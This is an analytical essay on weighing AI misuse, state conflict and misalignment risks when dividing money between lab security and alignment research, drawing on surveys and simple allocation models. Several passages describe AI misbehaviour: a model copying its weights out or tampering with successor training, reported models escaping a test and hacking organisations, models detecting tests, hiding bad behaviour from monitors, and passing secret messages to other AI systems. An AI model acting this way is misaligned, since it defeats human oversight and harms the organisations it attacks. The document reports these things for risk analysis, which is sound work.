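# How estimates of AI misuse, state conflict and misalignment shape the choice between security and alignment spending

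## What are the competing risks, and what do security and alignment spending buy?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to a catastrophe in several ways, and people trying to prevent one disagree about which is most likely. Some worry most about people using AI to kill on a large scale or seize power. Others worry about governments fighting over the technology, or about AI systems pursuing their own aims and taking control. The disagreement matters for budgets because money and skilled people are scarce, and lab security and alignment research compete for both. Lab security is the protection of an AI developer's models, code and computers from theft, tampering and unauthorised use. Alignment research is work on giving AI systems the aims their developers intend and checking that they have them.

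Security and alignment spending both concern trained AI models. A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them until the network performs well. These strengths are numbers called the model's weights, and a leading model's weights fill terabytes of storage. Anyone who copies the weights can run and alter the model without the developer's involvement. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Nobody can recall these models after release, so lab security can no longer prevent others from copying them.

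### Three routes to catastrophe

Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with an AI system, whether or not they are authorised to use it. The usual example is a biological weapon. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, also made a serious effort to produce biological weapons and failed. An AI system that supplied the missing expertise might let a similar group succeed. Uplift is how much an AI system improves someone's ability to cause harm, compared with what they could do without it. Nobody has a firm measure of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, notes that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The report also says it is hard to say how much the difficulty of getting materials still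 holds would-be attackers back.

In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Lisa Thiergart (2025) describes how AI competition could lead to conflict between states. In the scenario, American and Chinese developers are about equally advanced when AI systems begin to do most AI research themselves, and each advance then speeds up the next. The leading developer might reach a given capability only weeks before its rival, yet that lead could still be decisive. Each side therefore has a strong reason to sabotage the other's models, covertly if it can, and a government that catches its rival doing so may respond with force. The argument depends heavily on how long a sabotaged developer would need to recover, which Thiergart does not claim to know, because sabotage would achieve little if recovery took only days.

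Much of this would fall under what Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) calls "structural risks", which are harms that arise among many people, organisations or AI systems and that no change to a single person or system would have prevented. The paper leaves these risks out of its technical plan because they often need new norms or institutions. This caution applies to state conflict in general, since better security can hinder espionage but does not end the rivalry between states.

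Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. AI takeover is the extreme result, in which misaligned systems gain control that humans cannot take back. For example, a company might use a model to do the company's research after its tests missed an unintended aim the model picked up during training. The model could then copy its weights to outside computers, or tamper with the training of its successor, and gather resources until nobody can shut it down.

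People disagree about how seriously to take this risk. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that models develop all sorts of strange behaviour, that some of it will be persistent and destructive, and that more capable models can do more damage with it. This worry is harder to dismiss than the view, which he rejects, that training inevitably produces power-seeking machines. In early 2026 the international experts judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control. That July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had got out of a test and hacked three organisations on their own, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents a week earlier. These incidents make it hard to claim that AI systems act only where their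 developers put them.

### Weak attackers and powerful ones

"Misuse" covers two different worries. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates them by who misuses the AI. The first is that weak actors such as terrorists will gain destructive abilities that others cannot easily defend against. The second is that people who are already powerful will gain dominance over everyone else. For example, a head of government might stage a coup against the constitution, or a company's chief executive might use its AI systems to the same end. Amodei makes nearly the same distinction, between "misuse for destruction" and "misuse for seizing power".

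Lab security does far more against weak actors than against powerful ones. A terrorist group cannot train a leading model, so it has to use a developer's public service or obtain the weights. On the public service, the model may refuse and the company may be watching. With the weights, the group can remove the refusals and work unobserved. Lab security keeps the weights out of its hands, and it does not have to be superb to stop attackers of modest means. Security also helps against powerful outsiders, such as a foreign intelligence service, and against employees who exceed their authority. But a president or chief executive may not need to steal a model, and security cannot stop people with authority over a model from using it. To address that risk, Shlegeris looks to transparency, so that a small conspiracy cannot grab power unnoticed.

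The theft-dependent share of a risk is the part that exists only because models can be stolen or tampered with. Two people who are equally worried about misuse may still disagree about the value of security, because one is thinking of a stolen model and the other of a model's owner using it to stage a coup.

### What security money buys

Most discussions of security spending use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024). The scale has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attacker a system should withstand. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions with the resources behind each kind of attack.

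| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources for one operation | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multi-factor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers trying their luck | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Insider-threat programme, weights reachable only through restrictive software |
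| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use |

RAND words its definitions more cautiously at the highest security level. A system at SL1 can "likely" thwart its attackers, while one at SL5 could plausibly be claimed to thwart most of its attackers. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 out of reach for anyone. Thiergart informally estimated in May 2025 that most leading companies were around SL2 or SL3.

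Access control, the cheapest item, limits who can use the weights and how. At the higher security levels, even authorised researchers work through an interface that lets them use a model but not copy it, and sensitive operations need two people's approval. Hardened data centres add guards and hardware. Because the weights file is so large, limiting the speed of the building's outgoing connection also slows theft. If a physical device caps that connection at one megabit per second, a single terabyte takes about 93 days to transfer, even when every other defence has failed. Insider-threat programmes use background checks, monitoring and limits on each person's access to guard against employees who are bribed, blackmailed or angry.

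*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft of what the top of the scale would require. The whole development network has no connection to the outside world. Inside it, "weight enclaves", each within a single building, hold the most sensitive models and run only tested, cryptographically signed code. Staff need the highest of five grades of vetting to enter the most restricted areas unescorted. Much of this takes years to build, so the draft recommends that companies start on facilities and hardware now and keep the option of putting the full regime into effect later.

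Security is hard to buy in small amounts for two reasons. First, a strong defence in one place does not make up for a weakness in another. A perfect firewall, for example, does not stop a bribed engineer. The next unit of money or labour may therefore remove little risk until the last obvious weakness is fixed. Second, a rival wants more than the model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend the scale of protection levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques that make training more efficient, which can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. They expect the top two levels to reshape how a company works, even restricting researchers' travel and communication.

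### What alignment money buys

Alignment research starts from a weakness in how developers train models. Training rewards outputs that a judge approves of, so when the judge cannot tell a right answer from a merely convincing one, training rewards convincing answers. Shah and colleagues describe a system that gives confident but false answers that survive human scrutiny, even though it has the information needed to identify them as false.

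The proposed remedy has three steps. The first, amplified oversight, uses AI systems to help people judge work they could not judge alone. Developers then train the model on this better feedback. In the last step, robust training, they search for situations where the model needs feedback, so that it behaves as intended in circumstances its training did not cover.

Money also goes to tests of a model's aims, in which a tester builds a situation where misbehaviour would benefit the model and watches what it does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes this testing harder. A tester learns very little from a model that behaves well because it has detected the test. This has led to interest in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, which might supply evidence about its aims that does not depend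 on its outward behaviour. Even that evidence can become unreliable. Shah and colleagues caution against training a model on its monitor's verdicts, since the model may learn to hide the bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

Refusal training is hard to assign to either the security or the alignment budget. Teaching a model to refuse a request for a weapon recipe resembles alignment work and uses much the same techniques, but the DeepMind researchers list it under misuse because the adversary is the user.

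### Where the two budgets meet

Set against the risks, with misuse divided as Shlegeris divides it, the two kinds of spending work roughly like this:

| Risk | Lab security | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by weak actors | Direct: keeps copies without safeguards out of their hands | Indirect: can make refusals more reliable, or a stolen model more useful |
| Misuse by powerful actors | Direct against thieves, none against those in charge | Indirect: a model may refuse illegitimate orders, or carry them out better |
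| Conflict between states | Direct on theft and sabotage, none on the rivalry itself | None on theft or sabotage |
| AI takeover | Indirect: confines a misaligned model without changing its aims | Direct: works on the aims |

These entries describe mechanisms. Nobody has measured the sizes, and a "direct" effect can be tiny.

Alignment has double-edged entries because a model that faithfully does what its operator wants will also do what a murderous operator wants. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think methods without that side effect are possible in principle. If they are right, alignment spending without matching safeguards partly shifts risk from misalignment to misuse.

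Security's indirect effect on takeover is easier to picture. A misaligned model inside a company resembles a disloyal employee with unusual skills. Shah and colleagues borrow from computer security and treat it as an "untrusted insider" whose access the company limits and whose actions it monitors. This approach is called AI control. A network connection too slow for a spy to steal a model's weights is also too slow for the model to send them out itself. Abbey Chaver, of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, therefore counts securing computers against rogue AI as security work, along with securing AI against human attackers, but excludes interpretability and alignment training. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a case for funding this field, likewise lists a state stealing a model and an AI system copying itself out as the same kind of danger.

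Thiergart and colleagues say that defences against states and against misaligned models substantially overlap, but their draft contains no measures specific to misaligned models. Thiergart thinks containment could not hold a superintelligent system indefinitely but would allow time to find something better.

### Does the distinction survive AI agents?

*Reframing AGI Threat Models* (Richard Ngo, 2024), a talk based on research at OpenAI, proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) A misuser has to operate an AI tool, but only has to give an AI agent an instruction, which the agent then carries out. From then on, the agent's actions look the same as if it had formed the plan itself.

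Ngo argues that security and alignment also share technical problems. Monitoring users requires much the same machinery as monitoring models. Detecting a model that will one day switch to a hidden plan is the same problem as detecting one in which an attacker has planted a secret trigger. Secret messages that one AI system uses to make another do harm resemble jailbreaks, the inputs people use to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Ngo prefers to speak of "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AI systems that try to grab power illegitimately, without asking who is in charge within them.

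The reply to Ngo is that prevention depends on how an attack came about, which he treats as a detail. Shah and colleagues sort risks by remedy, because what works against a bad human differs from what works against a bad AI system. Suppose two models each break into a power grid. A thief stole the first and retrained it for the job. Better protection against theft would have prevented the attack, while better alignment at the company would have achieved little, since the thief could train it away. The second model formed its aim in training and attacked from inside the company that built it, using the access its work required. Protection against theft would not have stopped it, and the company needed to detect the aim earlier or confine the model more tightly.

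The distinction between misuse and misalignment matters for decisions about prevention, but much less for detection and response, where the same monitoring can detect both. The DeepMind researchers acknowledge that their categories overlap, as when a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help smuggle out its weights. Where the danger comes from is a crux for budget decisions, meaning a factual question whose answer would change someone's conclusion.

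Ngo's other argument, which is stronger, is that the size of the actor can matter more than whether a human or a machine is in charge. Someone who fears terrorists with biological weapons will want to keep powerful models closed, while someone who fears state weapons programmes may want the models open, because those states will have capable AI anyway and everyone else needs it for defence.

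## What probabilities do people give to each risk, and can they be compared?

Most published estimates of AI risk give a single number for AI as a whole, which is little help in choosing between security and alignment. A few surveys break the number down by source. In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers at organisations working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, one that kills everyone or permanently wrecks humanity's prospects, and estimated how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause.

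Three of the scenarios involved misaligned AI. In one, a single hostile system might quickly become able to dominate the world. In another, many systems might learn in training to seek influence, and push humans aside once they were capable enough. In the third, AI systems might pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, until people permanently lost some of their influence over the future. The other two scenarios were a war between humans that would not have been catastrophic without AI, and deliberate misuse outside such a war. There was also a box for anything else.

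The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each named scenario and 20% for "other". When the surveyors added up each person's answers for the three misalignment scenarios, the median total was 50%, so the median respondent thought misaligned AI was about as likely a cause as everything else combined. But answers varied widely. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. Respondents' median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant answering at random.

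These figures are out of date because they predate ChatGPT. Even by then, 69% of the respondents had lowered their estimate for the single hostile system since entering the field. The 2020 survey is still useful because the same people assessed misuse, war and misalignment side by side.

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked much the same community a different question. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. About 117 people received the survey, and the 44 who answered gave a median estimate of 30%. This estimate covers only misalignment and does not assume that a catastrophe has happened.

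### Newer surveys that separate the sources

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent figures. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and may revise their answers. The panel had 272 experts, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm in the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on that scale, such as permanent authoritarian rule.

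The table gives the average probability of catastrophe for the four risks most relevant to this subject, with 95% confidence intervals where the study reports them. The first misalignment figure is calculated from a reported fall of eight points to 9%.

| Risk | If current practice continues | If companies and governments take cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
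| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |

These categories don't fit the choice between security and alignment spending well. The "Weapons and cyberattacks" row covers misuse, but it includes both lone attackers and national weapons programmes, and lab security does far more against lone attackers. "Competitive dynamics" is defined as developers and governments racing each other and releasing unsafe systems as a result. This can happen without armed conflict, and the harm might come from a misaligned model, so the row is not simply an estimate of conflict between states.

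Each risk also had a different group of raters, because experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about. In weapons and cyberattacks, 84 claimed expertise, as did 125 in misalignment and 68 in competitive dynamics. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who specialise in a danger tend to be worried about it, so the comparison is partly between three groups of specialists.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers an open question instead of asking for probabilities: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They think that asking for forecasts hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. In June 2024, they wrote to 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers and got 3,718 answers to the question. Malicious use came first at 10.6%. "Misuse" followed at 9.9%, but this covered incorrect or inappropriate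 use as well as deliberate harm. Alignment and control drew 4.0%, concentration of power 3.9%, and existential risk 3%.

The London team reads the last figure as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets. That holds for claims about what concerns most AI researchers, but the figure is much weaker evidence about probability, since a researcher could put extinction at 10% and still worry most about the fake videos already in circulation. The survey also had a low response rate despite its size. The reported 7.6% counts everyone who opened the questionnaire, while the 4,260 usable replies amount to about 4% of the invitations.

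The sharpest disagreement is over misalignment. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe), examined the beliefs behind it. He surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning, 10% of those he contacted, and asked how much they agreed with nine statements. The answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and can be switched off, while others saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. Overall, 35% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, and 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced systems.

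Field's survey doesn't give probabilities for each source of risk, but it suggests what shapes them. Someone in the "tool" camp has little reason to fear takeover, so any worry they have about AI is presumably about the people using it. Safety researchers strongly disagreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, while industry engineers leaned towards agreeing. This contrast needs more caution because only about ten safety researchers took part, and most came from a single fellowship programme.

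### Surveys that give one figure for AI

Other surveys ask about AI as a whole. They cannot divide the risk, but they supply the total that any share has to multiply.

AI Impacts, a research group, has run the best-known series of surveys. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 authors from six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 answered. Its *FAQ* on the survey's methods sets out three versions of the extinction question, which the group assigned at random to see whether the wording mattered. The group ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 its leader, Katja Grace, still described those results as "coming soon".

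The more recent *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports answers collected in May and June 2026 from a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The panel began with more than 300 experts and 60 superforecasters. The questions about global catastrophe came with scenarios for AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid scenario it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

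A third group is much smaller and far more worried. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a gathering for people who lead work on such risks, polled attendees, and 59 agreed to publish their answers.

| Who answered | Event | By when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or equally permanent and severe disempowerment, from AI advances | No date | 5% |
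| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, within a time limit | 100 years | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, from human inability to control AI | No date | 10% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI-driven event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion | 2050 | 62% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
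| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% |

The choice of respondents accounts for some of this spread. People who attend a summit on existential risk mostly already believe the risk is large. Even among them, the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. An earlier forecasting exercise brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned experts put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

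Forecasts for particular routes to catastrophe are patchier. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large forecasting contest held in 2022, the median superforecaster gave a 0.8% chance to an engineered pathogen killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. That figure includes pathogens made without AI's help, so it is an upper bound for AI-enabled epidemics of that size, but it predates most of the evidence on how much AI can help a would-be attacker. The 2026 panel ranked cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure as the most likely sources of the smaller, 50-death event, followed by military systems. Deliberate weaponisation of AI by humans was in a lower tier, alongside transport accidents.

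The closest figure for misuse by the powerful is a forecast about democracy. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert on the panel gives about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. The forecast is not specifically about coups staged with AI, though experts who expected more backsliding pointed to better tools for surveillance and repression. The most direct estimate for war in any of these surveys is still the one from 2020, which gives war's share of the probability assuming that a catastrophe occurs.

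### Why the numbers resist comparison

The share of AI catastrophe risk that someone attributes to one cause must be multiplied by their overall probability of an AI catastrophe before it can be compared with an ordinary probability. Suppose someone gives an AI catastrophe a 10% chance and thinks misuse would be the cause in 20% of cases. Their estimate for catastrophic misuse is 10% × 20% = 2%. A second person gives an AI catastrophe a 50% chance and misuse a 10% share, which comes to 5%. In a survey like the one from 2020, the second person would appear half as concerned about misuse as the first, even though they consider catastrophic misuse 2.5 times as likely.

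This multiplication is valid only when both numbers come from the same person. Multiplying the 2026 panel's 10% by the 2020 survey's median share for misuse gives about a 1% chance of catastrophic misuse, but that need not be any expert's view. The two groups answered six years apart about different events. Median shares also need not add up to 100%. The six medians from 2020 total no more than 82.5%, although each respondent was dividing 100% among possible causes of a single catastrophe.

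The estimates also depend on conditions that are easier to overlook. The panel's 2% and 10% each assume a different pace of progress, so someone who thought the slow and rapid scenarios were equally likely, and the only possibilities, would estimate 6%. The Delphi figures assume a level of precaution. This matters for spending because a low estimate may already assume that the money will be spent. If someone says 5% because they expect companies to fix the problem, their estimate is not a reason to cut the budget for fixing it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, addresses this by giving a separate takeover estimate for each plan that companies might follow.

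The threshold for a catastrophe changes the numbers even more. The Delphi panel gave 21% for weapons and cyberattacks over five years, while forecasting tournaments gave 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. The tournaments required around 800 million deaths, whereas the Delphi study required one million, or a $100 billion loss with no deaths. Estimates also depend on whether the question is about takeover or extinction. In 2026, Buck Shlegeris put AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, and he mostly agreed with Greenblatt's guess that a takeover would lead to literal extinction about a quarter of the time. Together these imply a roughly 9% chance of extinction from such a takeover.

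Raising the threshold from a million deaths to existential catastrophe probably changes the order of the risks too. A terrorist group with a biological weapon might kill a million people without nearly ending civilisation, whereas an AI system's permanent escape from human control is irreversible almost by definition. Misuse should therefore make up a larger part of the million-death risk than of the existential risk. The survey results fit this, with weapons and cyberattacks ranking above misalignment in the Delphi study, while the three misalignment scenarios together dominated in 2020. But the surveys also had different respondents, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

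Estimates for different time spans can't be reliably converted by simple arithmetic, because the risk may change over time. It may peak while AI is new and fall as defences improve, or rise as models become more capable. Applying the Delphi panel's 21% separately to each five-year period from 2025 to 2100 would give a 97% chance of at least one such catastrophe (1 − 0.79¹⁵), but nobody on the panel claimed this. In the 2026 panel's rapid scenario, the chance of a global catastrophe is 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, so half the century's risk falls in its first half. A funder who wants to act before 2030 and one who is thinking about 2100 could accept all three numbers and still disagree about what is urgent.

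Finally, some scenarios belong in two categories. The most likely catastrophe in the Delphi study, at 21.5%, was "dangerous capabilities", which covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and plain failure. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI helping to make a biological weapon plausibly belongs both there and under weapons, so adding the two estimates would count it twice. The 2020 survey avoided double counting by classing misuse during an AI-driven war as war. This lowers the estimate for misuse, but anyone setting a security budget would care about a stolen model under either label. None of these surveys asked how much of each risk depends on theft, which is what that person most needs to know.

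### Are the answers settled beliefs?

A more basic objection is that many respondents have no probability in mind until a survey asks for one. A machine-learning researcher who distrusts abstract arguments may never have considered extinction a real possibility, but will still give a number when asked. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes two invited researchers with similar objections to the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part and doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven, of the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

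There is good evidence that estimates depend on how the question is asked. In one experiment, members of the public gave a median extinction risk of 5% when asked in the usual way. Another group, first shown examples of rare events such as death by lightning and then asked to answer in the form "1 in X", gave a median of 1 in 15 million. Specialists' estimates vary less, but they also depend on how the question is understood. One respondent to the 2021 survey answered 50% for misalignment, but added that the figure would be nearer 15% on the narrowest plausible reading of the question.

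AI Impacts concedes that experts' predictions are often inconsistent and that the results are rough estimates, but it defends the 5% figure. It argues that a person who meant one in a million would more naturally type 0 or 1 than 5, and that the many answers well above 10% are hard to explain as slips. It also reports that people who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as the full sample. This is strong evidence against the charge that worried researchers skewed the survey by replying more often. But it also fits the objection about settled beliefs, because 5% may simply be what people write when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

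One reply is that people's rankings of the risks may be more reliable than their probability estimates. A person can be unsure whether AI takeover has a 2% or a 20% chance and still be confident that it is more likely than catastrophic misuse. If so, the surveys could still guide a choice between security and alignment spending.

The Delphi study gives this some support. Every figure in the table fell by about two-fifths or more when precautions were assumed, but weapons and cyberattacks still ranked first, followed by misalignment and then competitive dynamics. Weapons and cyberattacks also came first when all the experts picked their three greatest concerns from the full list, with 26.8% choosing that category. The lead is thin, however. The confidence intervals for weapons and for competitive dynamics overlap heavily, and the two tied on average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. O'Donovan's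 team also found malicious use well ahead of alignment, but they measured worry rather than forecasts.

The 2020 survey suggests the opposite, but it also shows that a ranking can depend on how the risks are divided. Respondents rated misuse about as likely as each of the three misalignment scenarios, but far less likely than the three combined. If the survey had split misuse into terrorism, coups and corporate power grabs, and described misalignment in a single line, the same beliefs might have produced a different ranking.

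The 2023 survey of AI researchers produced clearly inconsistent estimates. Extinction through loss of control is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the group asked about loss of control gave a median of 10%, while the group asked about AI advances in general gave 5%. Respondents were assigned to the groups at random, so the groups are unlikely to have held very different views to begin with. Naming a mechanism seems to have made extinction feel more likely. A survey that describes takeover vividly and misuse vaguely, or the reverse, could skew how respondents rank the two risks in the same way.

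The reply holds up reasonably well within a single survey but badly across surveys. None of the surveys tested it on individuals. That would require asking the same people to rank misuse, war and AI takeover by how likely each is to kill a million people, and again by how likely each is to cause extinction, then repeating the questions some months later in different words.

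## How does a probability become a spending preference?

The surveys measure how likely people think each catastrophe is. The choice between security and alignment spending also depends on marginal value, which is how much risk the next unit of money or labour removes. The more likely catastrophe may not be the one where extra spending removes the most risk. Cancer causes about three times as much ill health worldwide as malaria, according to *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. A donor could accept that and still give to malaria, because bed nets are cheap and cancer research is expensive.

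Economists have used probabilities to estimate how much society should spend on AI risk in total. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death would be worth about $100,000 to each person. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year, though the figure depends on how well the spending works. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption each year to avoid even a 1% chance of doom. Both calculations support a far bigger budget than today's, but neither shows how to divide it between security and alignment.

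Some allocation decisions do not depend on the overall probability of catastrophe. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that must take extra computing power for safety research from either customers or research on stronger models. In the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if the company goes at full speed. Doing extra safety research early, with computing power taken from customers, lowers this to 51%. If the starting risk is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. The gain shrinks from 24 percentage points to 11, but the rule for choosing between the two sources stays the same because a lower overall risk reduces the benefit of taking computing power from either one.

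Security and alignment spending address different risks, unlike Gan's two sources of computing power, which both affect the same one. The choice between security and alignment therefore depends on the relative sizes of the risks and on how much of each risk spending can reduce.

### Comparing what each budget can reach

Let m, c and a be the probabilities of catastrophe from misuse, conflict between states and AI takeover, and let x, y and z be their theft-dependent shares. Suppose a sum of money would cut every theft-dependent part by a proportion S if it went to security, or cut a by a proportion R if it went to alignment. Security removes more risk when

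S(xm + yc + za) > Ra.

Alignment spending addresses only misalignment, while security spending addresses part of each of the three risks (AI misuse, state conflict and misalignment). The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the comparison.

| Risk | Probability | Theft-dependent share | Theft-dependent part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse (m) | 4% | 0.5 | 2.0% |
| Conflict between states (c) | 3% | 0.2 | 0.6% |
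| AI takeover (a) | 10% | 0.1 | 1.0% |
| Total | 17% | | 3.6% |

The part of takeover risk that depends on theft includes cases where a thief runs a stolen model with fewer precautions than its developer took and then loses control of it.

A security programme that cut the theft-dependent parts of the risk by 5% would remove 0.18 percentage points of risk. If the same money spent on alignment cut takeover risk by 1%, it would remove 0.10 points. Security would then be the better buy, even though takeover is more likely than misuse and conflict combined. Alignment spending would have to cut takeover risk by 1.8% to match security spending.

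Security stays ahead even if the probability of takeover, a, doubles to 20%. Its lead is then 0.23 points to 0.20, because some of the added takeover risk depends on theft. Alignment matches security only when a reaches 26%. If the theft-dependent share of takeover risk were 0.2 instead of 0.1, alignment would never match security. Security's 5% cut to a fifth of the takeover risk would equal alignment's 1% cut to all of it, and security would also reduce misuse and conflict.

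The misuse share has a much bigger effect. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 brings the theft-dependent total down to 2.0%, so reducing that total by 5% removes 0.10 percentage points, and the two budgets reduce risk equally. Someone might choose the lower share because they expect most attackers to use a public service or an open-weight model, or because the people they fear already control a model. Their estimate for misuse as a whole would still be 4%.

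The single figure for S is a simplification, because a defence that stops criminals may do nothing against a state. A programme that cut the theft-dependent part of misuse by 9% without affecting conflict or takeover would also remove 0.18 points.

A standard way to value a broad precaution is to add up the share of each risk it would prevent. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) consider a policy against nuclear terrorism that also prevents some biological attacks. They treat everything the policy would prevent as one combined catastrophe, whose frequency is the sum of the frequencies of its parts. *Optimizing Resource Allocation to Mitigate the Risk of Disruptive Events* (2025) gives an example from emergency planning in Iowa. With a budget of $700,000, its model selects five projects, one of them because it helps against floods, tornadoes, dam failures, bombs and several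 other hazards. Security spending could be justified the same way, if the shares of risk it prevents are large enough.

### When one failure makes the other irrelevant

Adding the risks together works well when each is small, but it overstates what a funder can gain when one is large, because preventing a theft achieves little if the developer's own model takes control anyway.

A second model allows for this. Suppose a good outcome requires that alignment succeeds and that nobody causes a disaster with a stolen model. Let A be the chance that alignment succeeds, T the chance of theft, and H the chance of disaster after a theft. The chance of a good outcome is then A(1 − TH). The next table, also illustrative, compares two improvements when T is 0.5 and H is 0.4.

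| Chance that alignment succeeds | Good outcome at the start | After halving T | After raising A by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 56% | 63% (+7 points) | 64% (+8 points) |
| 0.2 | 16% | 18% (+2 points) | 24% (+8 points) |

Halving the chance of theft, TH, from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.1 × A. That is 7 percentage points for someone who gives alignment a 70% chance and 2 points for someone who gives it 20%. Raising A by 0.1 adds 8 points for both. The first person should find the two improvements almost equally attractive, while the second should strongly prefer alignment.

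In the additive model, by contrast, more worry about takeover slightly raised the value of security. Two people who both think takeover is likely may disagree about whether to protect the weights simply because they have different models in mind. The pessimistic case for neglecting security depends on several disputable assumptions.

The first assumption is that failed alignment always ruins the outcome. Monitoring might catch a misaligned model, or its unintended aims might be fairly harmless. Suppose things still go well half the time when alignment fails. For the pessimist, halving T is then worth 6 points and raising A by 0.1 is worth only 4, so the preference reverses.

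It also assumes that a given sum raises A by 0.1 wherever A starts. Someone who gives alignment a 20% chance presumably thinks the problem is hard, and may doubt that the money would raise the chance to 30%. If the money instead raised A by one-seventh for everyone, the pessimist would gain 2.3 points from alignment and 2 from security. Those gains are in the same ratio as the optimist's 8 and 7, so pessimism would no longer favour alignment. If research instead removed a fixed proportion of the chance of failure, pessimism would be a very strong reason to fund alignment. The optimist's 0.1 removes a third of that chance, and removing a third of the pessimist's 0.8 would gain about 21 points. The choice therefore depends mainly on how tractable alignment is, which a probability of failure doesn't measure.

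Finally, the model assumes that security has no effect on A. If halving the chance of theft also raised A from 0.2 to 0.25, perhaps by giving the developer more time, security would be worth 6.5 points to the pessimist instead of 2.

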